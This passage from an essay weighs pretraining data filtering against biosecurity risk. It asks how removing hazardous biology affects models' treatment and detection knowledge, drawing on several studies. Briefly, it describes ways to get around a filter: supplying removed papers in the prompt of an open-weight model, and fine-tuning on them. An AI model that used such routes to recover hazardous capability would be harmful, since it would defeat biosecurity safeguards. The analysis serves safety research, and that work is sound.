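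The higher averages for three of the filtered models are not good evidence that filtering helps. For the best of the three, nearly all of the gain comes from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. Removing biology papers has no obvious connection to that skill, and the unfiltered model's score on the test differs by almost five points between the two sets of results.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern at Anthropic. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Scores did not fall significantly in natural science (measured by MMLU's chemistry and biology questions), prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole.

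Chen and colleagues looked closely at natural science because it is close to the hazardous material and so most likely to be harmed by a filter that removes too much. It suffered most when they tried stricter thresholds. At the threshold they chose, two-thirds of the measured hazardous knowledge remained, so the result is weak evidence about how much useful knowledge a model would lose if a filter were strict enough to remove most of the hazardous knowledge.

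In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised how little most scores fell after the keyword list removed about a tenth of the training data. This moved them towards the view that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. Their results support this view for general ability, but much more weakly for defensive knowledge, because a model could lose most of its knowledge of one group of diseases without much effect on an average over 57 subjects.

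### What the tests leave out

O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to check whether filtering preserved knowledge of harmless biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. This was sensible for their purpose, since a drop in either subject could have meant only that the filter was working. But questions about vaccines and antiviral drugs are most likely to be in virology, so the measure omits the part of biology where a loss of defensive knowledge would be easiest to see.

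The overall MMLU score is a poor measure of whether a filtered model has become worse at treatment and detection. Virology supplies 166 of the exam's questions and medical genetics 100, together 1.9% of the total. A 20-point drop in accuracy in both subjects would lower the overall score by only about 0.4 points. Four other medical subjects (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine) supply about 6% of the questions, but these mostly concern everyday medicine.

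Publishing the virology score separately would help a little, but with only 166 questions, a score near 45% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. The test could therefore detect a large drop but not a moderate one.

WMDP-Bio may measure some defensive knowledge. One question is about which immune response partly protects mice against a second strain of flu, which is useful to know when designing a vaccine. Another is about which modified virus is good at carrying genes into different kinds of cells, which is useful in gene therapy. O'Brien and colleagues count a lower score on WMDP-Bio as a success. Some of the drop could come from lost defensive knowledge, but they do not report results for defensive questions separately.

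Small models also have little medical knowledge to lose. A model that scores 45% on MMLU would be of little use to a doctor even without filtering, and today's leading models are far more capable. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has more effect on larger models, so tests on small models may understate any defensive loss.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard tests miss. In 2026, Roland and colleagues trained models with removable modules for virology and cybersecurity, which are closer to the relevant subjects. But the team tested how well those models predicted text from each field. A model can become worse at predicting virology papers without becoming worse at recognising an outbreak, or the reverse. The same is true of predicting security papers and detecting a network intruder.

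### When medicine itself is the target

Rathi and Radford tested filters whose target included treatment. Besides the exams described earlier, they gave their largest models common health questions that people type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering had a milder effect.

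In the published answers to a question about how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food poisoning, but gave several unrelated bacteria and a fungal toxin as the cause. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The one trained with token removal described it as a problem of cell division.

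When asked how to tell a cold from COVID, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" referred to low temperatures, and the document-filtered model's output stated that a cold occurs below 40°F. But when asked how to treat a clot in an artery, the same model sensibly suggested drugs that prevent clotting. The document filter had left many scattered medical passages in the corpus, which may be why the model could still suggest some common treatments.

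These models were small, and the unfiltered one made mistakes too. The filters were also designed to remove medical content, so the results don't establish how much treatment knowledge a narrower hazard filter would remove. They do show that a filtered model may answer without indicating that it lacks the relevant knowledge. None of the filtered models said that it did not know what botulism was, and a fluent false answer could be worse for a patient or a doctor than no answer.

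### Can a filtered model tell treatment from production?

A developer may want a model to answer questions about treating a toxin but refuse questions about making it. The model then has to tell these questions apart after the filter has removed most of the training documents about the toxin.

Rathi and Radford used linear probes to test a related ability, telling medical words from non-medical ones. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. If it can separate two kinds of text, the model already represents the difference in an accessible form. Probes on the filtered models did almost as well as probes on the unfiltered ones. The smallest token-filtered models lagged somewhat, but the gap closed as the models grew.

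Rathi and Radford then tested whether probes could separate two branches of medicine, neurology and infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered or document-filtered ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model mainly learns to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. This is enough to identify medicine as unfamiliar, but it doesn't help distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both are unfamiliar.

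The second test covered only the smallest models in the main series. The gap in the first test closed as models got larger, so the gap in the second might too. Treatment and production may also be easier to tell apart than two branches of medicine, because "How do I treat it?" and "How do I make it?" differ in ordinary verbs that a model learns from text about cooking and car repair. Less direct requests would be harder to tell apart. Either a hospital or an attacker could ask how long a toxin stays active, and a model that knows little about the toxin has less information for judging which one is asking.

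Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, but it did better when it only had to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence.

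Token removal made it easier to teach a model to refuse a whole subject, but token filtering also weakened the finer distinctions a model would need to answer only some questions within that subject. These experiments did not include a filtered model trained to answer treatment questions and refuse production ones.

### What happened when viral proteins were removed

Experiments on protein models measure lost scientific ability more directly. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins. The tests measured, among other things, how well each model predicted the effects of mutations.

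For this test, a model ranks a protein's mutations by how damaging it predicts they will be, and the team compares the ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Such predictions can help scientists anticipate how a virus might escape a vaccine, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

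In the largest models, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viruses by 0.124. The table breaks down the change, using the team's 95% confidence intervals for two of the virus families.

| Proteins tested | Sets of measurements | Change in correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All viral | 31 | −0.124 | not stated |
| Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV | 6 | −0.342 | −0.481 to −0.203 |
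| Flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue | 3 | −0.294 | −0.614 to +0.025 |
| The influenza family | 9 | −0.018 | not stated |
| Siphoviridae, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 | not stated |
| Non-viral | 186 | almost none | not stated |

Retroviruses account for just over half of the total loss but only six of the 31 sets. They are also the only family for which the team could be confident of any decline. The average loss of 0.124 is therefore probably much too low for an HIV researcher, and it is too high for a flu researcher, who would lose almost nothing.

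The small change for influenza may mean that the unfiltered model had learned little useful about flu proteins, rather than that its flu knowledge survived the filter. The type of model in this study is relatively weak on viruses even without filtering. On a separate task, predicting hidden amino acids, filtering tended to hurt performance most on the virus families that the unfiltered model handled best.

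Filtering had almost no effect on performance for non-viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation for non-viral proteins rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it. For viral proteins, it rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On a third test, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model scored 2.8 percentage points lower than the unfiltered one on viral proteins and 0.6 points higher on other proteins.

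This is good evidence that a filter can remove one subject and leave neighbouring subjects intact when the data is reliably labelled and contains no mixed documents. But the filter did not separate defence from misuse within virology, so the model lost predictions that both vaccine designers and attackers could have used.

Training on other data made up for part of the loss. When the team trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its average correlation on held-out viral measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. General knowledge of proteins therefore partly transfers to viruses. General medical knowledge might likewise help a language model with a disease filtered out of its training data, although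 prose and proteins are very different.

The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs add uncertainty. They also stopped training earlier than the developers of the original protein models did. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so longer training might have increased it.

### How precise could a filter be?

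People who have worked on filtering disagree about how much legitimate science a developer would have to remove. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, says that when the company removed only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the effect on what models could do in those fields was relatively small. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thinks a filter strong enough to make models truly unhelpful would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would greatly hinder beneficial research.

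A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team, speaking personally, replied that outsiders need more evidence before drawing that conclusion. Wei did not say how much related knowledge the models lost, how sophisticated the filters were, or whether Anthropic replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on similar subjects. The researcher said that adding general biology text had repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge in their own project. They also pointed out that the filtered models kept their scores in high-school and college biology while their WMDP scores fell close to chance.

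Another participant in the exchange doubted that any filter could remove all dangerous knowledge without removing anything else. People worked out how to make dangerous technologies from more basic science, so a sufficiently capable model might do the same. To prevent that, a filter would have to remove the basic science and everything that depends on it.

Wei's account is compatible with the published Anthropic results, which showed a modest drop in hazardous knowledge and no significant harm to natural science. One would expect this from a narrow filter that does little damage and also gives limited protection. The disagreement is about what happens as the filter becomes broader. The *Deep Ignorance* models support the more optimistic view, but they are small, and their biology score omits virology. Wei had access to the company's experience with more capable models but gave no figures.

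The effect on treatment and detection depends on how much a developer has to remove. If removing only the production passages is enough, doctors should lose little. If the developer has to remove most of virology and toxicology, the model will lose much of the treatment knowledge in those fields, even if the classifier is accurate.

### Giving the removed documents to trusted users

A filtered model can still use a document it is given. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that a company could keep the removed material in a restricted database and let the model consult it only when working with trusted users. A hospital's version of the model could then consult the toxin review, including its sections on diagnosis and treatment, but the public version could not.

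O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use material supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

This shows that the models could read unfamiliar biology, but the test was easy. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, and they always supplied the right abstract. A hospital's software would have to find the right document among thousands. The models had also trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so the test could not show how well they would use a 10,000-word review.

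O'Brien and colleagues also told Claude to avoid biodefence and ask about the science behind creating biological threats, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could get around the filter. Reading about treatment may be no harder than reading about production, but treating a patient usually involves more than finding one sentence in an abstract.

A doctor may also not know which document to request. If a patient has drooping eyelids, slurred speech and weakness that spreads down the body, an experienced doctor might think of botulism and look up the treatment. A model that never learned about botulism may not make that connection, and so may never search for the treatment. Supplied documents help most once someone suspects the right disease, so they help less with detection, which is largely the task of forming that suspicion. A search tool that matches symptoms with diseases could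 help, but the model would still have to judge whether the match was plausible.

Access would also be a problem, because the first doctor to see an unusual poisoning may work in a small clinic that has never applied for trusted status. A company that controls its own model already manages user accounts, so it could arrange access more easily than the journals in the H5N1 dispute could. It would still have to decide who qualifies and how quickly to approve them in an emergency.

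Some additional safeguards would also interfere with the arrangement. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts how a model internally processes hazardous text. The combined models were less likely to answer the biology questions correctly, even when they were given an abstract that contained the answer. This blocks an attacker who supplies a paper, but it would also block a trusted doctor with the same paper, unless the company ran a separate version without the safeguard.

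Anyone who obtains a removed paper can put it in an open-weight model's prompt, and the developer cannot restrict this to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little, because a person who can find the paper can also read it. That argument is strongest for a short abstract and weaker for a long technical paper that a novice would struggle to understand without help.

A trusted user could instead train the model further on the removed documents, so that it no longer depends on finding the right one. Restoring the largest protein model's lost performance on viruses cost less than $80 in computing time, although the extra training slightly worsened a smaller model's predictions for other proteins. Language models may need much more training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after further training on about 300 million tokens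 of WMDP-Bio papers. This resistance helps against attackers, but it would also hinder a hospital that wanted to restore the missing treatment knowledge.
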